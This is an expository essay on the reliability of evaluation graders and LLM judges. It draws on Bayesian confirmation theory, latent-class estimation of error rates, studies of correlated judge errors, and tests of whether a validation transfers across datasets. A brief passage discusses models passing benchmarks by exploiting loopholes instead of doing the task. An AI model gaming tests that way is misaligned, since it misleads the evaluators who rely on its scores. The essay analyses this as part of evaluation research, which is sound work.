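Suppose r = 0.2, a = 0.8, p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, which gives −0.25, and suppose the hypothesis starts at 0.5. Over 10,000 imagined cases, the numbers come out like this:

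| Situation | Cases | First report positive | Both reports positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true, reliable judge | 1,000 | 300 | 90 |
| Hypothesis false, reliable judge | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Hypothesis true, unreliable judge | 4,000 | 3,200 | 2,560 |
| Hypothesis false, unreliable judge | 4,000 | 3,200 | 2,560 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,800 | 5,220 |

The hypothesis is true in 3,500 of the 6,800 cases with a positive first report, so its probability rises from 0.500 to 0.515. It is true in 2,650 of the 5,220 cases with two positive reports, so its probability then falls to 0.508. A reliable judge would seldom rank the new model ahead on these benchmarks, because clear gains are rare even if the model is better. An unreliable judge ranks it ahead four times out of five. The probability that the judge is reliable therefore drops from 0.20 to 0.06 after the first report and to 0.02 after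 the second.

The effect is most widespread when the instrument is unlikely to be reliable, tends to give positive reports when unreliable, and tests for a result that is improbable even if the hypothesis is true. An untested judge that tends to favour newer models would fit this description if used on very hard benchmarks. If a second, independent judge scores the second benchmark, another positive report always raises belief in the hypothesis.

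These results also assume that the truth of the hypothesis and the reliability of the instrument are independent before testing. That is doubtful when a model grades its own answers, the default in Inspect, because a better model is probably also a better judge. Bovens and Hartmann examine links of this kind, where the case for the instrument depends on a theory that is more likely to be true if the hypothesis is true. They find that such a link tends to strengthen confirmation of hypotheses that were initially improbable and weaken it for those that were already probable.

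Bovens and Hartmann also consider calibration. An archaeologist who doubts a dating technique can test it on artefacts with dates chiselled into them. If she has none, she may have to compare the technique with another instrument that she trusts more but not completely. Checking a cheap judge model against a more expensive one is this second kind of calibration. Agreement usually helps, but they show that it can lower belief in the original hypothesis if the more trusted instrument is probably unreliable and the two agree on things that are unlikely to be true.

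### Faulty instruments that repeat their errors

Claveau (2013) objects in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that faulty instruments in science are usually biased, not random. Claveau imagines calculating the correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment, then running the same command on the same data again. If the correlation is misleading because a third factor drives both, it will be just as misleading the second time. But if Bovens and Hartmann's model were right, an unreliable procedure could give two different answers, and enough repetitions would be bound to produce a disagreement.

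His other example is OPERA, an experiment that appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Claveau thinks scientists would have been indifferent to a repeat with exactly the same equipment, because they suspected a systematic error that would have occurred again. A second group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam with a different detector, so it could get the right answer even if OPERA's detector had a defect. Such a defect is now the official explanation for OPERA's result.

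Claveau changes one feature of the model. An unreliable source now has a fixed bias, positive with probability a and negative otherwise, and gives the same report whatever the facts are. The first positive report has the same effect as before. A second report on the same question from the same source adds no evidence, because it must match the first whether or not the source is reliable.

In the earlier case with r and a at 0.2, the first positive report raises belief in the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.65. A second positive report from the same instrument raises it to 0.80 if unreliable instruments answer at random, but leaves it at 0.65 if they are biased. A second positive report from an independent instrument raises it to 0.77 either way. Claveau proves that if unreliable instruments are biased, a second report from the same instrument never raises belief more than one from an independent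 instrument, whatever the values of r and a.

In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier apply the biased model to different consequences of one hypothesis, which again corresponds to one judge and several benchmarks. Here too, a second positive report can lower belief in the hypothesis, even if the source is probably reliable. In one of their examples, the source has a 75% chance of being reliable, a and p are 0.33, and q is 0.01. Such a consequence is rare but is strong evidence for the hypothesis when it occurs. An example might be solving an olympiad problem that a much better model would solve a third of the time and an ordinary one almost never.

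In this example, the first positive report raises belief in the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79, and the second lowers it to 0.67. Two such successes are improbable even for a much better model, so a biased source becomes the more likely explanation. The probability of a positive bias rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first report and to 0.67 after the second.

Claveau and Grenier prove that, in their model, replacing one shared source with two independent ones always strengthens the evidence. When the source is shared, replacing one shared consequence with two different ones weakens the evidence in 28% of the possible combinations of values, although this is not an estimate of how often it happens in practice. They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb. An evaluator can therefore rely more safely on a second judge than on another benchmark scored by the same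 judge, if the two judges' errors are independent.

Two judges with the same prompt or similar training are at best partly independent, and making them slightly more independent can weaken the evidence. If both judges report on the same consequence, this can happen only when each has less than an 18% chance of being reliable. If they report on different consequences, Claveau and Grenier's numerical results indicate that it can happen whatever each judge's chance of being reliable.

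In all these models, a reliable instrument never errs, and an unreliable one gives reports that don't depend on the facts. Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, drop both assumptions. Their reliable instruments make random errors, and their biased ones tend to give positive reports but don't always do so. They point out that a long series of consistent reports from one instrument never looks too good to be true in Bovens and Hartmann's model, because it leaves out both systematic bias and the occasional errors of good instruments.

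A perfect record should sometimes cause suspicion. Suppose a sound judge gives the expected ranking 90% of the time, and a judge that rewards the style of newer models does so 99% of the time. If all twenty of an evaluator's results are expected, then by the odds formula the probability that the judge is sound falls from 0.50 to 0.13, because a sound judge would probably have produced a surprise or two.

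When biased instruments are only partly biased, the variety-of-evidence thesis still has exceptions, but they cover a much smaller range of cases, and the thesis holds in most of the cases that Osimani and Landes consider realistic. Their summary in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* discusses medical studies that a sponsor may have biased. Whether to repeat a study with the same set-up or a different one depends on how well a sponsored study would separate true hypotheses from false ones, compared with an unsponsored study, and not on how likely the bias is.

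### A broken parser and a judge that rewards length

Suppose the code that extracts answers to multiple-choice questions takes the first capital A, B, C or D in the reply, including the A in "A common mistake". The letter it finds will often be unrelated to the model's answer, so its verdicts will be close to random, with about one pass in four. Bovens and Hartmann's account describes this parser well as long as the evaluators keep using new questions. If they run it again on the same replies, it will make the same mistakes, as in Claveau's example of the repeated command.

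Over a whole benchmark, this parser would give every model a score near 25%, and their order would be mostly luck. That makes y about 0.5, so ten expected rankings would be strong evidence against the fault. The GPQA parser that missed letters in bold is closer to what Claveau describes, because it consistently marks down the models that use bold. If those are the weakest models, the ranking will look right, and expected results will be no evidence against the fault.

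A judge that rewards length fits neither picture exactly. Bovens and Hartmann say that their independence assumptions need relaxing when an unreliable instrument accurately measures a feature other than the intended one, and answer length is such a feature. A model that writes longer answers than its predecessor on one benchmark will probably do so on the next, so the results remain linked even after we know that the judge is faulty.

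This link can reverse the conclusion. Suppose there is an 85% chance that the new model writes longer answers than the old one. A judge that scores only on length will put the new model ahead on every benchmark if its answers are longer, and on none if they aren't. For a single result, y is 0.85, as in the middle row of the first table, where ten expected results raised the probability of a sound grader to 0.64. But this faulty judge produces all ten expected results with probability 0.85, while a sound judge, whose results are independent, produces them with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The probability that the judge is sound therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.29.

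Evaluators can count words to find out which model writes more, then look for a benchmark on which the model they expect to win writes the shorter answers. A judge that scored answers only by length would put the other model ahead there, so y would be zero and a single expected result would rule out the fault. A judge that gives length only some weight is more like Osimani and Landes's biased instruments. Its y would be low but not zero, so the evaluators would need several such benchmarks.

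## Estimating a grader's errors from pooled results without an answer key

The calculations so far classified graders as sound or faulty. To correct a score, an evaluator needs the grader's actual sensitivity s and specificity c. Estimating these from existing results would be convenient, but even if one judge has scored twenty benchmarks, the twenty pass rates may not be enough to determine both numbers.

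### One grader, any number of uses

The pooled results are not enough to determine the grader's errors, because they give fewer equations than unknowns. Each use of the grader supplies one equation, observed = t·s + (1 − t)(1 − c), and adds one unknown, the true rate t. The grader's s and c are two further unknowns. If they are the same in every use, N uses give N equations in N + 2 unknowns, so the evaluator is two equations short however many benchmarks are pooled. If s and c vary freely between uses, there are 3N unknowns.

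Take the judge with s = 0.95 and c = 0.90 again, and suppose that on three benchmarks it passes 27%, 52.5% and 86.5% of a model's answers. Many other judges could have produced the same three figures:

| s | c | True rate on benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.525 | 0.865 |

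The last row fits any set of pass rates, because the true rates could always equal the observed ones. One grader's pass rates alone can therefore never show that it makes mistakes. They can rule out some bad graders, but only if some of the pass rates are very high or very low. For example, a judge with s = 0.80 would pass only 80% of answers even if all were right, so it could not have produced the 86.5%, apart from sampling error.

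The evaluators can solve for s and c if they know the true rate in two of the uses and the two rates differ. The simplest way to arrange this is a known-answer check with one batch of right answers and one of wrong answers.

### Two graders on the same outputs

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when no test for a disease is free of error. Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. They warn against treating one imperfect source, such as a senior clinician, as always right, because its errors then distort the estimated error rates of everything compared with it. An evaluator does the same thing by checking a cheap judge model against an expensive one and counting every disagreement as the cheap judge's mistake.

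Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate two tests' error rates at once. Their method gives both tests to the same people, in two populations where the disease is not equally common. Each person has one of four results: positive on both tests, on the first only, on the second only, or on neither. The four shares add up to one, so each population supplies three independent frequencies instead of the one that a single test would supply.

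In an evaluation, the tests are two graders, the people are outputs and the populations are uses. S uses give 3S frequencies. The unknowns are the S true rates and four error rates, two for each grader:

| Uses | Frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |

Two or more uses of the grader give enough equations to estimate its errors. A second use helps because the two kinds of error appear in different proportions. On a hard benchmark, most answers are wrong, so most grading errors are passes that should have been fails. The reverse is true on an easy benchmark.

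Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Among 555 people from a school district in the southern United States, 14 were positive on both tests, 4 on the Mantoux only, 9 on the Tine only and 528 on neither. Among 1,322 people from a sanatorium in Missouri, the corresponding numbers were 887, 31, 37 and 367. From these eight counts, they estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. In 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, although the patients came from the same sanatorium study and the comparison does not cover false positives.

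The method needs three conditions. The true rates must differ between the uses, which is easy to arrange with benchmarks. The graders' error rates must stay the same across uses, which is doubtful when the uses are as different as proofs and summaries. And the graders must be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an output is correct, knowing that one grader erred doesn't help us predict whether the other did. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less plausible in their own example, which uses two skin tests.

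Even when all three conditions hold, the equations have two solutions. For example, if one solution describes a true rate of 0.30 and two good graders, the other describes a true rate of 0.70 and two graders that usually pass wrong answers and fail right ones. This is the swapped-label problem again, and evaluators can only choose between the solutions by assuming that at least one grader is better than chance.

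Hui and Walter also give the general count. With R graders whose error rates are constant, the number of uses must be at least:

S ≥ R / (2^(R−1) − 1)

The minimum is two uses for two graders and one use for three. Three graders produce eight patterns of verdicts, which give seven independent frequencies, enough to solve for the seven unknowns in one use. Each use can therefore be solved separately, so the three graders' error rates don't need to be constant across uses. For a single grader the formula's denominator is zero, so no number of uses is enough.

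*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) had already shown how to estimate the error rates of several observers who record facts about patients when nobody knows the truth. With graders, the calculation might start from the majority verdict on each output. It estimates each grader's error rates as if those verdicts were right, then uses the error rates to revise the verdicts, giving more weight to graders that seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", but it is guaranteed only to find the values that best fit the model. If the graders' errors are linked, the model is wrong, and the best fit may be far from the truth.

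### Two judges that err together

Suppose two judges, A and B, each give the wrong verdict on 20% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones. They mark 1,000 outputs on a hard benchmark, where 30% are correct, and 1,000 on an easy one, where 80% are. Their combined verdicts depend on how their errors overlap. In the "half shared" rows, both judges err on 10% of outputs, A alone on another 10%, and B alone on another 10%.

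| Benchmark | Errors | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Independent | 220 | 160 | 160 | 460 |
| Hard | Half shared | 280 | 100 | 100 | 520 |
| Hard | Always together | 380 | 0 | 0 | 620 |
| Easy | Independent | 520 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Easy | Half shared | 580 | 100 | 100 | 220 |
| Easy | Always together | 680 | 0 | 0 | 320 |

If the errors are independent, Hui and Walter's method correctly estimates an error rate of 20% for each judge and true rates of 0.30 and 0.80. If the judges always err together, they agree on all 2,000 outputs, just as two perfect judges would. The method then estimates that neither judge ever errs and that the true rates are 0.38 and 0.68, so a real difference of 50 points between the benchmarks shrinks to 30.

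The half-shared case is more worrying because evaluators are unlikely to take perfect agreement at face value. In the half-shared case, the judges agree on 80% of outputs, as two decent but imperfect judges might. The method estimates their error rate at 11%, a little over half the real figure, and fits the counts exactly, so the evaluator can't detect the mistake from the fit. Adding more benchmarks would not help if the judges' errors overlap to the same degree on each, because independent errors of 11% would fit those counts just as well.

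Adding a third judge can make matters worse. Suppose A and B always err together, and a better judge, C, errs independently on 10% of outputs. If half the outputs are correct, C disagrees with the other two on 26% of them. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that judges err independently, so it treats A and B as perfect because they never disagree, and attributes every disagreement to C's errors. It therefore estimates C's error rate at 26% and the others' at zero, although C is the most accurate of the three.

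The rate at which two judges disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate, even if their errors aren't independent. Whenever they give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of outputs, their error rates must average at least 10%. Their agreement rate doesn't set a maximum, because both can be wrong about the same output.

### How far judge models share their errors

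The most direct evidence on whether judge models err independently comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which compares language-model judges with decision models. Decision models choose among fixed answers and return probabilities without writing out any reasoning, so they might be expected to err on different cases than language models do. The study used two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three inexpensive language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five assessed the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human judgements.

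Rao and Callison-Burch found that 96.0% of the language models' verdicts on Jev's most confident errors repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors too.

Some of these shared errors may be faults in the labels. On the criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On a set of learners' essays, for example, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels could produce this pattern, as could a rating convention that the human raters followed but the judges were not given. The 96.0% overlap also covers only the confident errors, not all errors. Still,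 a figure 46 points above what independent errors would produce is hard to reconcile with the assumption that Hui and Walter's method needs.

Larger surveys of how models answer questions suggest that the overlap is general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a HELM leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face one. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they chose the same option 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

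Choosing judges from different companies therefore gives only limited protection against shared errors. Models from the same company did share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, agreement on wrong answers was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in a model's accuracy, and about 2.2 points higher when two models had the same developer. An evaluator's two best available judges may therefore make the same mistakes.

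These figures are not quite the ones that the two-grader method requires. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had already got wrong. With a verdict of pass or fail, two wrong judges always agree, and what matters is how often they are wrong on the same output. A measure called error consistency captures this by comparing how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

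k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For two judges that each err on 20% of outputs, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In the half-shared case, the observed agreement is 0.80, so k is 0.375, where 0 would mean independence and 1 would mean complete overlap. But the expected agreement depends on the judges' accuracy, so an evaluator who sees only that two judges agree on 80% of outputs can't tell whether k is 0.375 with an error rate of 20% or 0 with an error rate of 11%.

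Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the measure to distinguish different wrong answers and account for the probability a model gives each option. They then tested whether similarity affects judging. They selected 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro and had 39 models answer each one twice, once with options and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing an answer key.

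All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Accuracy explains part of this, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for it, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Judges given an answer key would presumably show less of this bias, since they would rely less on their own knowledge.

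Kim and colleagues found the same thing in a simpler set-up, where one model acted as judge and its answers to the HELM questions were the key for marking the others. Models less accurate than the judge generally scored too high, because they got credit for mistakes they shared with it, while more accurate models scored too low. A judge's error rates therefore depend on which model it is marking, which breaks the constancy condition as well as the independence condition. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pairing of judge and tested model against true answers, a demanding form of separate validation.

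A judge model and grading code are closer to Hui and Walter's X-ray and blood test, because code that compares numbers and a model that reads explanations are unlikely to be misled by the same wording. But if both compare the output with the same answer key, both will be wrong wherever the key is wrong, and the method will treat their agreement as evidence that each is accurate.

### Finding faulty items from many models' answers

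Pooled results are much more useful for finding a fault that affects only some items. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) make the best case for using them in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They use a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell, instead of one pass rate per model. They look for questions that strong models fail and weak models pass.

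Their argument starts from the habit of summarising a model by its mean score. If that score captures everything the answers reveal about the model's ability, and answers to different questions are independent once ability is fixed, then the answers must follow the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each tested model a single ability θ and each question a single difficulty z, and the probability of a correct answer is:

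P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Greater ability raises this probability on every question, so success on one question can't be negatively correlated with success on another, or with the total score. If a question does have negative correlations, a human expert should look at it.

Truong and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models on each. Experts, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. In the benchmark with the highest share of real flaws, 42 of the 50 questions had them. Some questions had wrong answer keys, such as one that defined a parsimonious statistical model as one with too many variables. Others revealed errors in the grading code. For a question about the price of popsicles in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7"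 but rejected "$7.00", which is how the question itself wrote prices.

The 84% is the highest of nine figures, and it depends on how many flawed questions there were to find. When Truong and colleagues separately inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of grading. At that rate, choosing 50 questions at random would yield about 15 invalid ones. Precision also doesn't measure how many faults the method missed, and none of Truong and colleagues' three statistics caught all the known ones. Still, their statistics found known faults in GSM8K faster than the two simpler methods they tested, and the expert found 16 faulty questions there that an earlier systematic review had missed.

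The method treats most of the benchmark as a standard and looks for questions that don't fit. It never estimates s or c, so it doesn't contradict the counting argument. It works only if most questions and most verdicts are sound. It can't detect a fault that affects all the questions alike, because there are no unaffected questions to compare them with.

We can see this by adding an imperfect grader to the model. If it has the same s and c on every question, and its errors on different questions are unrelated, the covariance between any two questions becomes:

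observed covariance = (s + c − 1)² × true covariance

For the judge with s = 0.95 and c = 0.90, the multiplier is 0.72. The correlations become weaker but none becomes negative, so no question stands out. The method should catch a grader that swaps pass and fail on one question, because that question's correlations with the others change sign. But if the grader swaps them on every question, s and c are both zero, the multiplier is (−1)² = 1, and all the correlations are the same as with a perfect grader.

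A judge that rewards length can also go undetected. Models that write long answers would score higher on all the questions than models that write short ones. The table would show a single trait, as the Rasch model requires, but that trait would be answer length instead of ability.

The method can also flag sound questions. Truong and colleagues show that negative correlations can appear when a sound question tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. They also found that precision rose with the number and variety of models, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Shared errors limit this method too, because a hundred models with similar training provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones.

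None of this is possible with published averages alone. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Position* that benchmark results should include every model's response to every item, and they have started OpenEval, a public repository for such data. Repeated use of a component is much better evidence about it when its users publish individual verdicts.

### Testing a judge against itself

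Another way to avoid an answer key is to check whether a judge contradicts itself. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a test, SAGE, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, partly because they distrust human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers to each. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. The first measure is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changes when the order is reversed. The second is the smallest number of preferences that would have to change to make the judge's choices a consistent ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent on the second measure even if reversing the order never changes its preferences.

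In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B contradicted itself on 76.2% when the order of the answers changed. At least one of every two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, so they could establish without any labels that at least 38% of its verdicts were wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 13 judges they tested, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all six answers came from the same model.

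Feng and colleagues also claim that consistency can stand in for accuracy. Judges that did well on SAGE tended to do well on two benchmarks that have answer keys, with rank correlations of about 0.80 for LLMBar and 0.89 for RewardBench2. Some of SAGE's questions come from RewardBench2, which may have raised the second correlation. Both correlations compare rankings of a varied group of 13 judges. They don't give any one judge's error rate, and they could be high even if all 13 shared a bias.

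*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge can repeat its scores almost perfectly and still be a poor judge. Two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average of nine human raters. Llama was the less accurate judge despite being more consistent, and it scored answers 23 points too high on average. Disagreement among the humans can't explain the low correlations, since the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The study is small, with two weak judges and answers from a single very weak model, GPT-2, so its correlations may not carry over to current judges.

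Llama 3 8B did very badly on Feng and colleagues' test and almost perfectly on Tiwari's. It compared two answers in the first and scored one at a time in the second, but the first check was also stricter. Tiwari repeated the same request, which can't reveal a fixed bias because the bias gives the same result each time, as in Claveau's example of running a command twice on the same data. Feng and colleagues changed the order of the answers, which should make no difference, and so exposed judges that respond to order. Their test can't expose a judge that always prefers the longer answer. Changing the order doesn't change which answer is longer, and ranking answers by length never produces a cycle, so this judge would get a perfect result on both of SAGE's measures.

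## Whether a grader validated for one use is validated for the next

Consistency tests miss steady biases, so finding them requires comparing the grader's verdicts with verdicts known to be right. Suppose a team has done this for one benchmark and has good estimates of its judge's sensitivity and specificity. The labelling took weeks, so the team would like to reuse those estimates when it runs the same judge on a second benchmark.

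### Valid for what purpose

Educational testers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, since schools and employers often use tests for purposes their designers never planned. In 2014 the American Educational Research Association and other professional bodies defined validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular purpose. By this definition, anyone who calls a test valid must also state what it is valid for. A vocabulary test might support conclusions about a child's reading level without supporting a decision about whom to hire.

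Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this definition to AI. They imagine a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately. From the same score, one person concludes that the model can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, and another concludes that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second conclusion needs much more evidence, because reasoning can't be observed directly and it includes abilities, such as common sense, that olympiad problems hardly test. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a benchmark too weak to support the broader claim may still support the narrower one.

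Some psychologists disagree with the definition. Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that validity is a property of the test itself, regardless of how the test is used. On their view, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. For graders, though, that causal link can vary between uses. A judge's verdict may depend mostly on correctness when it grades short factual answers, but mostly on style when it grades long proofs. Someone who shares Borsboom's view would therefore still need to check the judge on both tasks.

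The purpose can also determine which harness to use. Suppose a model scores higher on its developer's own harness than on a common harness that treats every company's models alike. Someone comparing the model with its rivals should use the common harness's score, while someone who plans to run it with the developer's software will learn more from the score on the developer's harness. Zhao and colleagues treat a harness's reliability and a benchmark's validity as separate problems, and here both harnesses could be working perfectly while only one suits a given conclusion.

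Cheating raises a similar problem for graders, because a model may pass by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Someone deciding how much work to delegate to the model should count that as a failure, but someone worried about what it could achieve by any available means might count it as a success if similar loopholes exist outside the test. Whether a pass is the right verdict therefore depends on the conclusion an evaluator draws from it, and checking the code can't settle which conclusion that should be.

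### The same judge on different outputs

Even when the purpose stays the same, a judge that did well on one set of outputs can mislead on another. This can happen without any change in its error rates. Take the judge with s = 0.95 and c = 0.90 and move it from a benchmark on which the model is right half the time to a much harder one on which it is right 5% of the time:

| True rate | Verdicts that are right | Published score | Passes that are wrong |
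|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 92.5% | 0.525 | 9.5% |
| 0.05 | 90.3% | 0.14 | 66.7% |

On the hard benchmark, nearly all the outputs are incorrect, and the judge passes 10% of the incorrect ones. These mistaken passes outnumber the deserved ones by two to one, so the published score is almost three times the true rate. The judge's overall accuracy has barely fallen, and a team that had checked only that would see no reason for concern. The same arithmetic applies when a judge looks for something rare, such as dangerous replies from a model that almost always refuses.

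If the team knows s and c, it can correct the score of 0.14 back to 0.05. But a small error in specificity distorts the correction more on the hard benchmark. If the specificity there is really 0.88, two points lower than the team believes, the corrected figure is 0.072 instead of 0.050, an overestimate of 45%. On the easier benchmark, the same error would only change the corrected figure from 0.500 to 0.512. An estimate of specificity that was precise enough for the first use may be too rough for the second, even if it is nearly right for both.

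The error rates can also differ between models, as they did when one model's wrong answers were more convincing, and the ranking may then reverse. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers from any model, but rejects 80% of model A's wrong answers and only 65% of model B's. Model A is right 55% of the time and B 50% of the time. Their published scores are:

A: 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.585

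B: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.625

B comes out four points ahead of A when it should be five points behind. A smaller difference in specificity would also reverse the ranking, since B would overtake A if the judge caught fewer than 73% of B's wrong answers.

Labelling outputs from both models and pooling the labels makes this worse. If the team samples equally from each model, it will find that the judge rejects about 72% of wrong answers overall. Correcting both scores with that figure gives A 0.493 and B 0.557, so B's false lead grows from 4.0 points to 6.4. The team has real labels and a correct formula, but the specificity it uses is an average across the two models and isn't accurate for either one alone.

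### Eight scorers that swap places

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) investigates how often error rates change this much in practice for tools that check citations. These tools score how well a cited source supports a sentence in a model's answer. The paper compares eight of them with human labels on 1,610 examples from four datasets that researchers usually treat as versions of one task.

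The table below covers three of the eight. The entailment model was trained to judge whether one passage implies another, BERTScore compares the wording of two texts using a language model's representations of the words, and MiniCheck was designed to check claims against documents. Each figure is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen supported sentence higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing would give 0.5.

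| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.904 | 0.692 | 0.884 |
| LFQA | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.565 | 0.569 | 0.577 |

A team that validated all eight scorers on AttributedQA would choose the entailment model, which did best there, but on LFQA that model was barely better than chance. The scorers' ranking tended to reverse between the two datasets, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Differences in difficulty can't explain this, since a harder dataset would lower all the scores without changing their order.

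It would help if evaluators could predict such failures from a description of the dataset, but the length of answers and sources does not seem to fully explain them. LFQA has long answers and AttributedQA has short claims, but the entailment model was again the best of the eight on HAGRID, which also has long answers. LFQA's sources are also longer, averaging 321 words compared with 103 for AttributedQA, and Ding and colleagues found that the entailment model tended to do worse where sources were longer. Yet when they compared examples with sources of similar length, it still scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. They do not claim to know the cause.

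Ding and colleagues also tried a rule similar to pooled confirmation. They chose the scorer with the best average on three datasets, used it on the fourth, and repeated this with each dataset left out in turn. On average, the chosen scorer fell 0.172 short of the best one. With AttributedQA left out, for example, the chosen scorer was BERTScore, which scored 0.69 on that dataset, while the best scorer reached 0.90. Using the entailment model on all four datasets would have been better, despite its failure on LFQA.

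The first comparison used only four datasets, and one unusual dataset can dominate an average that small. The best scorer also varied by dataset in a second comparison, which used eight other datasets with 7,336 examples. Four different scorers were each best on at least one dataset, and the entailment model's score ranged from 0.494 to 0.946.

MiniCheck gives some reason for optimism. It was never more than 0.06 behind the best scorer on the four original datasets, so a team that used it throughout would have lost little by not searching for a better one. But this would have been hard to know beforehand, because when either AttributedQA or LFQA is left out, a different scorer had the best record on the other three datasets.

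Language-model judges also did better on some datasets than others. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 of the examples, 40 from each dataset. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83, but with the human labels at only about 0.47. Kappa, like error consistency, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On AttributedQA, the two judges matched the human labels 93% and 88% of the time, but on ExpertQA only 58% and 63%. Percentages based on 40 examples are rough, but a fall of 35 points is too large to be due to chance.

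Some of that fall may be due to the labels. Ding and colleagues call ExpertQA underspecified, and none of the eight automatic scorers did well on it. But a team that had validated either judge on AttributedQA would still have been wrong to expect similar agreement with people on ExpertQA. Checking whether the judges agreed with each other would not have revealed the problem, because judges that make the same errors still agree. The study concerns individual sentences, and Ding and colleagues say they have not shown that changing the scorer would change how complete systems rank.

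### Tested parts and tested wholes

Software engineers have long had to decide how much testing a reused part needs. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, proposed eight axioms that any rule for deciding when a program has been tested enough should satisfy. An example of such a rule is that the tests must take every branch in the code at least once. Two of the axioms concern the relation between a program and its parts.

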